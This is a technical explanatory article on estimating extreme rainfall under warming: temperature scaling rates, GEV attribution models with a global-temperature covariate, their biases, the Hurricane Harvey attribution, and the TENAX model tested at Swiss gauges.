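This uncertainty matters because climate models project lower relative humidity over most continental land in summer. Lenderink and colleagues therefore checked whether models could reproduce the patterns in their observations. Seven simulations used a 12 km grid and represented thunderstorms with approximate formulas. Five used a grid of about 2.5 km, fine enough to simulate the larger updraughts directly.

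All but one of the coarse models produced their heaviest rain at higher relative humidity than observed. In dry conditions in inland France, several showed almost no increase in rainfall extremes between dew points of 10 and 20 °C, whereas observed extremes increased at close to twice the CC rate. If these models wrongly suppress heavy rain in dry air, they may underestimate how much extremes will increase in drier summers.

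The fine models agreed better with the observations and with each other. Most of them produced heavier rain in drier air at a given dew point, as observed. But in dry conditions in inland France, their average rate was close to the CC rate, about half the observed rate, and most of them made the French climate too dry. Their forecasts are more trustworthy than the coarse models', but a better match with today's weather does not guarantee a correct response to warming.

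### Mixing seasons and places

Drobinski and colleagues attribute the French hook mainly to a difference between seasons. In autumn the Mediterranean is still warm, and winds can drive moist air from it up the mountains of southern France, producing very heavy rain at mild temperatures. Summer days are hotter but drier, and much of their rain depends on sea breezes. The falling side of the hook therefore reflects a shift from autumn mountain storms to summer weather that lacks the same source of lift. It is little evidence of how rainfall would change if the autumn storms became warmer.

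Dew point does not solve this problem. The tenfold difference that Switanek and colleagues found between May and July extremes in the Upper Colorado River Basin occurred at the same dew point, 5 °C. Air with the same dew point can have very different relative humidity. At a dew point of 5 °C, relative humidity would be 62 percent on a 12 °C day in May and 23 percent on a 28 °C day in July.

Location has a similar effect. In July, at a dew point of 11 °C, the heaviest 1 percent of hourly amounts averaged 5.83 mm at stations above 1,800 metres and 1.49 mm at lower ones. In winter, high stations have lower dew points than low stations but much larger daily maxima. A line fitted to data from all the stations would therefore attribute the effect of altitude to dew point. When Switanek and colleagues expressed the data relative to each station's monthly normal, the winter relation between dew point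 and daily extremes became positive.

Pooling also makes samples look larger than they are. In the Colorado data, an hour in the top 1 percent had about a 40 percent chance of being followed by another, compared with 1 percent if hours were independent. On average, these extremes became nearly independent only about 24 hours apart. A thousand wet hours may come from far fewer storms, so a method that treats each hour as independent will give error ranges that are too narrow.

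After correcting for local and monthly norms, Switanek and colleagues still found that the scaling rate varied through the year. The median rate for the heaviest hour of the month ranged from 4.6 percent per degree of dew point in January to 17.0 percent in June. A single annual rate would be too high for winter and too low for early summer. Their method fits one exponential curve to each case, so it cannot represent rainfall that increases with dew point and then decreases.

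### From warmer days to a warmer climate

In *Future increases in extreme precipitation exceed observed scaling rates*, Bao and colleagues (2017) argue that day-to-day slopes can underestimate the effect of climate change. For example, if an engineer in tropical northern Australia used a slope of minus 13 percent per degree as a forecast, she would reduce her design rainfall by 24 percent for 2 °C of warming. With O'Gorman's long-term estimate from tropical gauges, 9 percent per degree, she would increase it by 19 percent. The difference in sign is hard to dismiss, although the comparison is loose because the first rate describes hourly rain in one region and the second describes daily rain across the tropics.

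Warmer days differ from cooler ones in more than temperature, as at the invented station in the first section. In the tropics, a hot day in the rainy season is often one without cloud or rain. Lenderink and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing Bao and colleagues as well as Zhang and colleagues (2017). They give wind patterns and atmospheric stability as examples of conditions that may change differently.

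There are two arguments for a more limited use of day-to-day slopes. The first concerns the direction of cause. In *Temperature-extreme precipitation scaling: a two-way causality?*, Barbero and colleagues (2018) found that heavier rain came with larger temperature drops in the hours before it. If cooling produces much of the negative slope, analysts can reduce the error by using dew point or by measuring temperature before the cooling begins. This answers the objection about cooling but not the one about changing weather patterns.

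Lenderink and colleagues use the slopes to test climate models rather than to forecast rain. In their view, a model should reproduce the observed dependence on dew point before anyone trusts its projections, though passing this test is not enough. This position is reasonable and compatible with the finding by Sun and colleagues that, within a single model, places with high day-to-day rates did not generally have high long-term rates.

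Researchers can also compare years instead of days. Zhang and colleagues used the average dew point of wet days in each season, and Switanek and colleagues used monthly averages. The comparison then stays within one season, and a single storm has little influence on the average. Switanek and colleagues fitted their model to daily extremes from one half of 1951–2024 and used it to predict the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. On their scale, where a perfect forecast scores 1, the model with normalised data scored 0.76, a fixed rate of 7 percent per degree scored 0.68, and a model fitted to raw data scored 0.66.

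These scores show that a relation estimated in one period can remain useful several decades later. But they measure how well the model predicts average rainfall in months up to 3 °C above or below normal, and most of those departures are ordinary year-to-year variation. A model could score well and still predict poorly the smaller, slower change that comes with a warming climate.

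## How is temperature put into an extreme value model, and what does the physics add?

The usual model for heavy rain has the location and scale of the GEV distribution grow by the same percentage for each degree of rise in global mean surface temperature (GMST), and keeps the shape constant. Physics suggests the covariate and the form of the curve, but the percentage has to come from rainfall records. One gauge's record is far too noisy to estimate it, so analysts pool many gauges, use climate models or assume the Clausius–Clapeyron (CC) rate. GMST is also an imperfect covariate, because El Niño and other natural swings can change it and local weather together.

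### The model for rainfall

World Weather Attribution (WWA) is a group of scientists who estimate how far climate change has altered individual weather disasters, often within weeks of the event. In the group's protocol, Philip and colleagues write the rainfall model as

μ = μ₀ exp(αT/μ₀)

σ = σ₀ exp(αT/μ₀)

with ξ constant. T is the smoothed GMST, measured as a difference from some reference level, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the location and scale when T is zero. The slope α is in millimetres per degree. Dividing it by μ₀ turns it into a fractional rate, so a location of 50 mm and a slope of 3.4 mm per degree give the familiar 7 percent. The analyst has four numbers to estimate (μ₀, σ₀, α and ξ) and chooses the values that make the recorded maxima most probable.

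The exponential form comes from the CC relation and keeps the location and scale above zero at any temperature. For heat extremes, WWA uses a simpler model that shifts the whole distribution by a fixed number of degrees, but a linear shift in rainfall would produce negative amounts if extended far enough.

Giving location and scale the same factor keeps their ratio constant, which is part of what hydrologists call the "index flood" assumption. Whether the scale grows along with the location makes a large difference for rare storms. With a location of 50 mm, a scale of 12 mm and a shape of 0.1, the 100-year amount is 120 mm. If both location and scale grow by 14.5 percent, the 100-year amount does too, reaching 137.5 mm. If only the location grows, the 100-year amount rises by 6 percent, to 127 mm, because the other 70 mm of the original amount depends on the scale and shape, which haven't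 changed.

The shape parameter is held constant mostly because records are short. If it varied with temperature, a few large storms in a short record would determine the forecast for the far tail.

A physical argument also supports stretching the whole distribution by one factor, and *Precipitation Extremes and Water Vapor* (Neelin, Martinez-Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) reviews it. Most of the difference between a moderate storm and a severe one comes from the winds that bring moist air together. If warming doesn't change the statistics of these winds and increases moisture everywhere by 7 percent, every storm yields 7 percent more rain.

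Neelin and colleagues doubt that the winds can stay the same. Condensing the extra vapour releases extra heat, and rising air has to carry that heat away. In the tropics, the moisture and heat budgets nearly balance within a storm, so more moisture forces the circulation to change. In the climate model they discuss, the circulation's contribution tends to be larger for rarer events. The rarest storms would then intensify by a larger percentage than ordinary annual maxima, contrary to what the extreme value model assumes.

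The more realistic of the fine-scale European simulations described earlier behaved in this way for hourly rain. A single factor fitted to annual maxima depends mostly on ordinary years, so it would understate such an increase. Philip and colleagues cite studies of longer-lasting rain in which large sets of simulations supported the constant ratio. They add that researchers can currently test the assumption only with model data, and only where the simulated rain has a clear trend.

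### Probability ratio and change in intensity

Once the four parameters are known, the analyst can evaluate the distribution at any temperature. WWA usually compares today's climate with that of the late nineteenth century. If p₁ is the yearly probability of a storm at least as large as the observed one in today's climate, and p₀ is the same probability in the cooler climate, then

probability ratio = p₁/p₀

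A ratio of 3 means that such a storm has become three times as likely. The change in intensity compares amounts of equal rarity instead:

change in intensity = exp[α(T₁ − T₀)/μ₀] − 1

The two measures are easy to connect because the whole distribution stretches by one factor. In the example, 2 °C of warming at 7 percent per degree multiplies every amount by 1.145. Exceeding 120 mm, the old 100-year storm, is then as likely in a given year as exceeding 105 mm was before, so it recurs about every 44 years. At 14 percent per degree, the factor is 1.30, the equivalent amount is 92 mm, and the old 100-year storm recurs about every 21 years.

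| Amount | Return period before warming | After 2 °C at 7% per degree | After 2 °C at 14% per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mm | 10 years | 5.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 120 mm | 100 years | 44 years | 21 years |
| 169 mm | 1,000 years | 390 years | 169 years |

The change in intensity is the same in every row, but the probability ratio at 7 percent per degree rises from 1.9 for the 10-year storm to 2.6 for the 1,000-year storm. This ratio, which newspapers tend to quote as the number of times likelier a storm has become, also depends heavily on the shape, the parameter that is hardest to estimate from the record. The same 14.5 percent increase in intensity would turn the 100-year storm into a 33-year storm if the shape were zero, and into a 54-year storm if it were 0.2.

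WWA estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap. The analyst draws years at random from the record, allowing repeats and keeping each year's rainfall together with its GMST, then refits the model to the new sample. She repeats this about 1,000 times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the confidence interval. If the interval for the probability ratio excludes 1, the change is statistically significant. Physics can also inform the significance test. Where earlier research has established that short, heavy rain should intensify, Philip and colleagues accept a one-sided test, which needs less evidence to find an increase.

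Including the storm that prompted the study tilts the trend upwards, because the analysis would not have been done without it, but excluding it discards a real observation. WWA has generally left the storm out of the fit while requiring that the fitted distribution give it a nonzero probability.

Philip and colleagues illustrate the method with the August 2016 floods in southern Louisiana. They pooled three-day rainfall from 19 stations on the central Gulf Coast, each with at least 80 years of data. They estimated a return period of about 500 years in the current climate, a probability ratio of 2.8 (95 percent interval 1.7 to 3.8) and a 17 percent increase in intensity (10 to 21) since 1900. Because some storms affected several stations, the 19 records were equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

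### How much should the physics decide?

An analyst can use the physics only to choose temperature as the covariate, and estimate from the data how location and scale respond to it. She can also assume, as WWA does, that both change by the same exponential factor, and estimate one slope. Or she can fix that slope at the CC rate and estimate no trend. Each option leaves less to estimate from the record than the one before.

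To calculate the gain in precision for the example, suppose that a gauge has 50 years of independent annual maxima and that the world warmed steadily by 1 °C over that time. The table gives the standard error of the fitted change in the 100-year amount, calculated with the usual large-sample formula for the GEV distribution.

| What the physics supplies | Slopes to estimate | Standard error, in percentage points per degree | Main source of bias |
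|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Location and scale separately | 27 | A false covariate |
| Covariate and form | One common slope | 12 | Rare storms that respond differently from ordinary ones |
| Covariate, form and slope | None | 0 | A true rate other than 7% |

Even the 12 points leave a wide range. If the true rate is 7 percent, the 95 percent interval from one gauge would typically run from about −16 to +36 percent per degree. The engineer cannot tell from her own record whether heavy rain is increasing at the CC rate, increasing at twice that rate, or declining. She would need at least 15 independent gauges with records of this length to distinguish a rate of 14 percent from one of 7 percent.

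Fixing the slope at 7 percent per degree removes this noise and is usually the better choice with only one gauge. An estimated slope is then typically off by 12 percentage points. Assuming 7 percent gives a larger error only if the true rate is below about −5 or above about 21 percent per degree, and most of the regional rates that Sun and colleagues found were well inside those limits. With the equivalent of 50 independent gauges, the typical error of the estimated slope falls below 2 points, so assuming 7 percent is better only if the true rate is between about 5 and 9 percent.

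When the slope is fixed, the confidence interval doesn't account for error in it. If the true rate were 14 percent, the engineer would design for 137.5 mm after 2 °C of warming, but the 100-year amount would be 156 mm. If the true rate were 2 percent, about the median for Mediterranean gauges, she would design for 10 percent too much rain. In both cases her interval would be narrow, and more years of data would not widen it.

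A compromise is to treat the CC rate as an expectation that strong evidence can override. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst states a range for the slope before looking at the gauge record, for instance 7 percent give or take 4. If the record alone gives 20 percent give or take 12, the combined estimate is about 8 percent, because the range based on physics is much narrower than the one from the record. The result therefore depends heavily on the width of the starting range, which cannot be derived from the CC relation because the relation does not describe updraughts.

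Some analysts impose no curve relating the distribution to temperature. Schröter, Tivig and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the GMST covariate and the time slice method*, describe fitting a separate, ordinary GEV distribution to each of two 30-year periods, one past and one present. The German weather service, where they work, considers this approach as valid as the covariate method. Separate fits allow any change between the periods, including a change in the shape parameter. But the approach needs six parameters instead of four, ignores the years in between, and requires an observed record long enough to contain both periods. It also cannot be extended to a climate warmer than either period unless a climate model supplies data for a third.

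### GMST as an indirect covariate

GMST is an indirect covariate because a storm responds to the air that feeds it, which warms at a different rate from the globe. The fitted slope therefore combines how much the region warms per degree of global warming with how rain responds to that regional warming. The regional dew point would be a more direct covariate, though it has the difficulties described earlier. The TENAX model of Marra and colleagues starts from the temperatures at which rain falls.

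An indirect covariate can mislead when something else affects both it and the local extremes. El Niño, for example, warms the globe slightly for a year or so and changes the weather in many regions much more. The four-year smoothing may not remove all of this effect, and it removes little of the slower natural swings in the Pacific and Atlantic.

A hypothetical example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that natural swings typically move the smoothed GMST by 0.05 °C either way, and that heavy rain in one region increases by 10 percent for each 0.1 °C of natural warming. With no greenhouse warming, an ordinary regression of the logarithm of rainfall on GMST would estimate an increase of almost 160 percent per degree. Now add 1 °C of steady greenhouse warming over a century, to which rain responds at 7 percent per degree. The estimate falls to about 10 percent per degree, because most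 of the variation in GMST now comes from greenhouse warming. With only 50 years of data and half a degree of greenhouse warming, it would be about 18 percent. A longer record reduces this bias mainly because it contains more warming.

Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2025), in *On the Attribution of Weather Events to Climate Change*, looked for this effect in a climate model. They used an 1,800-year simulation in which greenhouse gases, volcanic activity, sunlight, land use and air pollution stayed at 1850 levels. They cut it into 18 segments, each about as long as a real record, and fitted the extreme value model to each segment as WWA would. Any link with GMST in these segments had to be natural. For comparison, they did the same with 35 simulations from the same climate model that included the real increase in greenhouse gases.

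The three events chosen were two heatwaves and a drought, all of which World Weather Attribution had studied, and none involved heavy rain. For the heatwaves, the slope is the number of degrees the local extreme temperature changes for each degree of change in global mean surface temperature.

| Event | Median slope, no change in greenhouse gases | Median slope, with greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
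| Heat during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Siberian heatwave of 2020 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Madagascar drought of 2019–21 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

In the Australian case, nearly every segment had a large positive slope even though there was no human influence. Sherman and colleagues think El Niño is the most likely reason. If it warms Australian heatwaves by 1 °C and the globe by 0.2 °C, the fitted slope will be 5 °C of heatwave warming per 1 °C of global warming. They conclude that a nonzero slope is not by itself evidence of human influence. These results show how large the slopes were, but not the false alarm rate, which is how often the complete test would find a significant change in a climate without one.

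The unforced simulation shows that the bias exists but overstates its size in a real record. Greenhouse gases have caused most of the change in GMST over the past century, as they do in the second column of results, where the Australian median is only 0.4. Sherman and colleagues call the case of natural variability alone artificial, but they still suspect that the slope of about 2 in the Australian observations is too high, since it lies near the top of the range from the simulations with greenhouse gases. They may be right, but their single model may also respond too weakly over Australia. Land generally warms faster than the globe, so one would expect a slope above 1.

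Their analysis of Siberia shows that a single station's record can establish little, even for temperature. The fitted slope at one station was 1.8, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 4.8. Unlike WWA, they included the record-breaking day of 2020, and the bootstrap results fell into two groups, apparently depending on whether a sample contained that year. In the simulations, a record of the usual length gave an interval from about 1 to 4, and ten times as much data narrowed it to between 2 and 3.

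Sherman and colleagues propose adding another covariate, an index of El Niño or of whichever natural climate variation matters locally. They also recommend trying the method on simulations with and without human emissions before applying it to an event, to find out which natural influences the model must include. However, the extra covariate adds another coefficient to estimate from the same record, and only 5 of the 35 Australian simulations with greenhouse gases showed enough improvement in fit to justify including even the GMST term.

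Lu and colleagues used carbon dioxide concentration instead of GMST for the Gulf Coast. Doing the same here would eliminate the problem in the unforced simulation, because a constant concentration cannot be correlated with anything. In a real record it would reduce the bias, because El Niño hardly disturbs the long rise in carbon dioxide. But warming lags behind carbon dioxide, so the fitted slope would no longer translate directly into a rate per degree.

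### The reply from climate models

WWA's main defence is that it attributes events using climate models as well as the observed trend. Otto, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution*, accept that local influences such as land-use change can never be known perfectly in the real world, so they repeat the fit on climate models, where the analyst knows what drives the change. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge this step and limit their criticism to the observational part.

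Before a climate model can be used, its ratio of scale to location and its shape parameter must agree with the observed values within their uncertainties, after all its rainfall is multiplied by a constant to correct it. Analysts normally leave the trend out of this test, which prevents them from choosing the models that confirm the observations. When the observed record is short, the test is easier to pass because the uncertainties are wide and overlap easily.

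Otto and colleagues then combine the results in stages, working with logarithms so that the errors are closer to a normal distribution. They average the estimates from the different observational data sets and give the average a variance of

σ²_obs = σ²_nat + σ²_rep

Here σ_nat is the uncertainty from natural variability, estimated by the bootstrap, and σ_rep is the representation error, estimated from the disagreement between data sets. They are separate terms because all the data sets describe the same history, including the same chance events, so averaging them cannot reduce σ_nat. If natural variability contributes 5 percentage points and the data sets typically disagree by 3, the total is about 5.8. With only one data set, the disagreement is unknown, so the method leaves out σ_rep. The method does a similar calculation for the climate models, with the spread between models as the second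 source of error, and then combines the models with the observations.

This answers the objection about land use and other local causes well, but it is a weaker answer to the one about El Niño. Otto and colleagues treat natural swings as noise that widens the interval, whereas the simulations by Sherman and colleagues suggest a systematic error that can push the slope the same way in nearly every century. Climate models also produce El Niños, so if analysts fit each simulation against its own GMST, the simulated slope can be biased just as the observed one is, and agreement between the two would prove little. Averaging GMST over many runs of one model would largely solve this, because El Niños occur in different years in each run.

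WWA has sometimes corrected for natural swings directly. In a study of unusual warmth near the North Pole, it removed the effect of a slow Atlantic oscillation from the whole record before fitting the trend, which is close to what Sherman and colleagues ask for. In a study of the 2015 Ethiopian drought, it removed the effect of El Niño from that year only. This showed how much El Niño had worsened the drought but did not change the fitted trend.

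Otto and colleagues also concede that the usual way of fitting a GEV distribution to a short record biases the return periods, and therefore the probability ratios. They consider the change in intensity more reliable than the probability ratio. This is consistent with the example above, where the same increase in rainfall gave quite different return periods depending on the shape parameter.

### Hurricane Harvey

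In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey stalled over Texas and flooded Houston, killing more than 80 people. *Attribution of extreme rainfall from Hurricane Harvey, August 2017* (Van Oldenborgh, Van Der Wiel and colleagues, 2017) analysed its heaviest three days of rain. The gauge at Baytown recorded 1,043 mm, an amount with an estimated return period of more than 9,000 years even in the current climate.

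Gauge records since 1880 showed that extreme rainfall in the region had intensified by 12 to 22 percent. The world had warmed by about 1 °C, so this was roughly twice the CC rate. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues suggest that heat released by condensation had strengthened the winds or updraughts as well as the moisture supply. They also examined three sets of simulations with 25 km grid cells. One gave about twice the CC rate and another gave the CC rate. They excluded the third because its extreme rain on the Gulf Coast was unrealistic.

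The combined estimate was that global warming had made the rainfall about 15 percent more intense (8 to 19 percent) and such an event about three times as likely (1.5 to 5). World Weather Attribution's *Climate change fingerprints confirmed in Hurricane Harvey's rainfall, August 2017* gives the same central figures. Including the climate models lowered the bottom of the intensity range from 12 percent to 8 percent, close to the increase that water vapour alone would produce. The evidence for an increase above the CC rate is therefore much stronger in the rain gauges than in the simulations. Because only two sets of simulations were usable, the disagreement between models is also poorly known.

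Risser and Wehner (2017), in *Attributable Human-Induced Changes in the Likelihood and Magnitude*, studied the same storm using only gauges and fewer physical constraints. They let the location and scale respond to warming separately and included El Niño as a second covariate. For the worst-hit parts of Houston, their best estimate was an increase of 38 percent, and they considered at least 19 percent likely. Their less constrained model had larger uncertainties, as Philip and colleagues point out and as the calculation for one gauge would suggest. Because Risser and Wehner accounted for El Niño and still found an increase well above the CC rate, El Niño is unlikely to explain the excess, although slower natural swings could have contributed.

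The Louisiana estimate of 17 percent is not independent confirmation, because it comes from the same coast and partly the same storms. Still, the increase is about twice the CC rate or more in all three analyses. For 1 °C of warming, an engineer in Houston using a fixed slope of 7 percent would have added 21 mm to a design storm of 300 mm. With the combined estimate from Van Oldenborgh and colleagues, the engineer would have added 45 mm (range 24 to 57 mm).

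## Can the effect of warmth on storms be separated from the temperatures at which it rains?

A GEV distribution fitted against GMST can show that heavy rain has increased, as it did around Houston, but not why. Storms may have become heavier at any given temperature, or more of them may have formed in warm air. The TENAX model describes these two effects separately, with one curve for how hard it rains at each temperature and another for how often storms occur there. To project future extremes, an analyst changes only the second curve and the number of storms. This works well at Swiss gauges, but it assumes that storms at a given temperature will be as intense in a warmer climate as they are today, which may not be true.

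### From single storms to annual maxima

Marra and colleagues designed TENAX for downpours lasting up to about an hour. It uses every storm in the record, not only the largest of each year. Following *A Unified Framework for Extreme Sub-daily Precipitation Frequency Analyses* (Marra, Borga and Morin, 2020), they count rain as a new storm after 24 dry hours and keep each storm's peak intensity. Hydrologists call these peaks "ordinary events" because most are unremarkable. TENAX pairs each peak with the average air temperature T over the 24 hours before it.

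The first part of the model gives the probability that a storm at temperature T peaks at no more than x:

W(x; T) = 1 − exp{ −[x/λ(T)]^κ }, with λ(T) = λ₀ exp(aT)

This is a Weibull distribution whose scale λ grows exponentially with temperature, in line with the Clausius–Clapeyron (CC) relation. A value of a = 0.07 means that λ grows by about 7 percent per degree. The shape κ controls the tail, and a smaller κ makes very heavy storms more common. The heaviest tenth of storms largely determine the fit, because for the rest it uses only the fact that they stayed below a threshold.

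The second part describes the temperatures at which storms occur:

g(T) = 2/[σ Γ(1/4)] exp{ −[(T − μ)/σ]⁴ }

Here μ is the average temperature of storms, σ sets their spread, and Γ(1/4) is a constant, about 3.63. The fourth power gives the bell curve a flat top and steep sides. At Aadorf, a station in north-eastern Switzerland, this shape comes from a summer bell curve and a winter one lying side by side. pyTENAX's *Background & Theory*, the documentation for the model's software, warns that other regions may need a different curve.

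The third part is n, the average number of storms a year. Averaging W over all temperatures gives the distribution F for a storm chosen at random, and from it the distribution G of annual maxima:

F(x) = ∫ W(x; T) g(T) dT

G(x) = F(x)ⁿ

The power of n appears because a year's maximum stays below x only if every storm does. If each of 80 storms in a year has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding some amount, the probability that none does is 0.999⁸⁰, or 92 percent. The GEV distribution describes the maximum as n becomes very large, whereas TENAX uses the actual number of storms. TENAX also uses more of the data, since a 38-year record with 80 storms a year contains about 3,000 storms, 300 of them in the top tenth, but only 38 annual maxima.

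### Shifting the temperatures

Suppose that κ and n stay fixed and every storm occurs in air that is D degrees warmer. A storm that would have formed at T now forms at T + D, where the scale is larger by the factor exp(aD). Since x enters W only through the ratio x/λ,

W(x; T + D) = W(x exp(−aD); T)

The same factor applies at every temperature, so it passes unchanged through the integral and the power:

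G_new(x) = G(x exp(−aD))

Every return level, from the 2-year to the 1,000-year amount, therefore grows by the factor exp(aD). With a = 0.07 and D = 2 °C, the increase is 15 percent. If the climate warms by 2 °C but rainy days warm by only half as much, the increase is about 7 percent. This distinction matters in places such as Germany, where the air before rain seems to have warmed far less than the annual average.

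The table shows what other changes would do at an illustrative station with a = 0.07, λ₀ = 1 mm an hour, κ = 1.1, μ = 10 °C, σ = 13 °C and 80 storms a year.

| Change | 100-year hourly amount | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 mm | |
| All storms 1 °C warmer | 31.4 mm | +7% |
| All storms 2 °C warmer | 33.7 mm | +15% |
| Spread σ 20% larger | 35.8 mm | +22% |
| 5% fewer storms | 29.1 mm | −0.7% |
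| Half as many storms | 26.4 mm | −10% |

A wider spread of temperatures has a large effect because the rarest downpours come from the warm end of the curve. At this station, only about 7 percent of storms form above 21 °C, but they account for roughly 90 percent of those that exceed the 100-year amount. Increasing σ by 20 percent moves the warm end up by about 2.6 °C without changing the average. At Aadorf, Marra and colleagues found that a 20 percent wider spread had about as much effect as 3 °C of warming. A projection based on average warming alone could therefore be badly wrong.

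Losing storms has little effect by comparison. If the number of storms halved, the new 100-year amount would equal the old 50-year amount, which is not far below the old 100-year amount. At Aadorf, the number of storms would have to double to match the effect of 1 °C of warming. This assumes the lost storms are a random sample. If summer storms became rarer and winter ones did not, the temperature curve would also shift towards colder temperatures, and extremes would fall by much more.

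### Eight Swiss stations

Marra and colleagues fitted TENAX to 10-minute rainfall recorded from 1981 to 2018 at eight Swiss stations between 273 and 3,294 metres above sea level. They compared the results with the Swiss weather service's official return levels, which come from GEV fits to a longer record. The average difference was 5.3 percent, and the largest was 19.7 percent, for the 100-year amount at the mountain station Piz Corvatsch. Every estimate lay within the official uncertainty range. At Aadorf, TENAX gave a 50-year amount of 29.7 mm in 10 minutes, compared with the official 26.4 mm.

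The model also reproduced the hook at Aadorf, although its scale rises with temperature without limit. Marra and colleagues simulated as many storms as the real record contains and calculated the 99th percentile in each temperature class. The percentile fell at the hot end because so few storms occurred there. This supports the sampling explanation for the hook at this station.

A harder test is to predict rainfall that was not used in the fit. Marra and colleagues fitted the intensity curve W at Aadorf to data from 1981–1999 and used it to predict the annual maxima of 2000–2018. They updated only three quantities to their observed values for the later period. The mean temperature of storms had risen by 0.46 °C, the spread of those temperatures had grown by 6 percent, and the number of storms had risen by 1.8 percent. The predictions followed the later maxima well.

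The test is encouraging but can't establish the size of a. By the equivalence found at Aadorf, the wider spread had the same effect as about 0.9 °C of warming, so the total change was equivalent to 1.4 °C. Extremes should then have risen by about 16 percent at Aadorf's fitted rate of 11.8 percent per degree, or about 10 percent at the CC rate. If annual maxima vary as much as in the engineer's town, chance alone would typically make the averages of two 19-year periods differ by 10 percent, so the test could hardly distinguish these rates.

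Under a very high emissions scenario, the 10-year amount rises by 13 to 38 percent by the end of the century, depending on the station, in the median projection from ten climate models. Lugano and Altdorf have similar changes in temperature and storm numbers, but the increase is about 13 percent at Lugano and 35 percent at Altdorf. The difference comes from the intensity curves, so it matters how well data from a single station can determine them.

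### Heavier tails in warmer air

With κ fixed, all storms at a station intensify by the same percentage per degree. Marra and colleagues also allowed for a shape that changes with temperature:

κ(T) = κ₀ + bT

The intensity that a share q of storms at temperature T exceed then grows at the rate

d ln(x)/dT = a − (b/κ²) ln[ln(1/q)]

A negative b makes the tail heavier as the air warms, so the rarest storms intensify fastest. At the illustrative station with b = −0.015, the intensity that 1 in 10 storms exceed rises by 9.4 percent per degree at 20 °C, and the intensity that 1 in 10,000 exceed rises by 13.0 percent.

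Earlier studies with TENAX found no significant value of b in the Alps. In *Temperature dependence of precipitation tail heaviness in the TENAX model*, Thomas, Vohnicky and colleagues (2026) looked for one in hourly records from 4,181 gauges in four countries. Each gauge had at least 10 complete years of records.

| Country | Gauges | Share with a significant b | Average b per °C |
|---|---|---|---|
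| Japan | 1,207 | 36% | −0.013 |
| United Kingdom | 913 | 44% | −0.024 |
| Germany | 696 | 14% | −0.012 |
| United States | 1,365 | 28% | −0.015 |

Chance alone would give about 5 percent of gauges a significant b. In every country, most of the significant values were negative. Neighbouring gauges share storms, so the percentages are less certain than the number of gauges suggests, but the geographic pattern also points to a real effect. In the United States west of 105°W, nearly half the gauges had a significant b, and 94 percent of those values were negative. Germany had no such pattern, and random error could explain most of the differences between its gauges.

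Thomas and colleagues tested whether b should be fitted at every station by generating artificial records of 10, 20 and 30 years from known parameters, 1,000 times for each case, and comparing the fitted return levels with the true ones. When the true b was negative, setting it to zero gave return levels that were too low, especially for rare storms. Fitting b freely removed this bias on average but sometimes gave absurdly high return levels, mostly when the records were short. These overestimates occurred even when the true b was zero.

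Underestimating κ causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount, because κ appears as 1/κ in the exponent. Many storms in the record lie near the level that 1 in 10 exceed, so the data determine that level fairly well. At a given temperature, the intensity that 1 in 8,000 storms exceed (the 100-year storm, if there are 80 a year) is 3.4 times as high as that level when κ is 1.1. If the fitted κ is 0.2 too low, the ratio becomes 4.5, which overstates the rare storm by 32 percent. If it is 0.2 too high, the ratio is 2.8, which understates it by 17 percent. Errors of this size are quite possible, since an error of 0.02 in b changes κ by 0.2 for storms 10 °C warmer than average, and the fitted values of b in Germany had a standard deviation of 0.017.

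Thomas and colleagues therefore advise against estimating b from one station with only 10 to 20 years of data. They recommend using a regional average where enough long records exist, and otherwise setting b to zero, with a warning that estimates of the rarest amounts may be too low. Analysts face the same compromise between noise and bias with the slope of the GEV model.

### Circulation as a second influence

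Andria, Borga and Marani (2025), in *Thermodynamic Versus Large-Scale Controls on Extreme Precipitation*, also build extremes from ordinary events but consider large-scale atmospheric circulation as well as local temperature. They conclude that temperature and moisture control most of the change in hourly extremes and that the rate of increase must depend on the return period. For daily rain, they find that circulation matters most, in ways that no method based on the CC rate can represent.

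A later conference abstract, *Redefining Clausius-Clapeyron Scaling to Disentangle Local Thermodynamic vs Large-scale Circulation Controls* (2026), describes 605 stations across the United States, plus 456 with dew point data. Andria and colleagues grouped the stations by climate zone to obtain stable relations. Like Thomas and colleagues, they found that the hourly tail becomes heavier in warmer, moister conditions. The agreement is useful because the methods differ: Andria and colleagues estimated separate parameters for each temperature class, then examined the trend in the shape parameter. But both studies used American gauges, so the data are probably not independent.

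Their conclusion about daily rain seems to conflict with the worldwide gauge records, in which the largest daily total rises at about the CC rate. Both can be true if circulation causes most of the variation at any one place and its effects partly cancel in a global average. That cancellation is of little help to a hydrologist estimating a daily design amount for one town. Because TENAX uses temperature as its only covariate, it is better suited to short downpours than to daily totals.

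### Would the same temperature bring the same storm?

TENAX estimates the effect of temperature much more precisely than the GEV model does. At Aadorf, a quantile regression on storm peaks gave 12.3 ± 0.8 percent per degree, whereas a slope fitted to 50 annual maxima against GMST had a standard error of 12 percentage points. TENAX is more precise because it draws on a wider range of temperatures. Air temperatures vary by more than 20 °C between storms at a single gauge, while the globe has warmed by only about 1 °C.

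This means that *a* is a day-to-day scaling rate and often reflects the difference between summer and winter. At the invented station in the first section, TENAX would have overestimated the later rainfall, as any other day-to-day forecast would. Separating intensity from storm temperatures doesn't remove the seasonal effect from the intensity curve.

The mix of rain types is the most likely source of such an error. If c(T) is the convective share of storms at temperature T, the intensity curve is itself a mixture:

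W(x; T) = c(T) W_c(x; T) + [1 − c(T)] W_s(x; T)

where W_c and W_s are the curves for convective and stratiform rain. For W to stay the same in a warmer climate, c(T) must stay the same too. This would happen if temperature itself determined whether a storm was convective. But if the season or the weather pattern determines it, a front that arrives in warmer air is still a front, and the convective share at that temperature falls.

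If rainy days warm by 2 °C, the rate for all events together in the Swiss lightning data of Molnar and colleagues implies 28 percent more rain in the heaviest 10 minutes. Their rate for events with lightning implies 19 percent, and the stricter German analysis by Da Silva and Haerter would imply about 14 percent.

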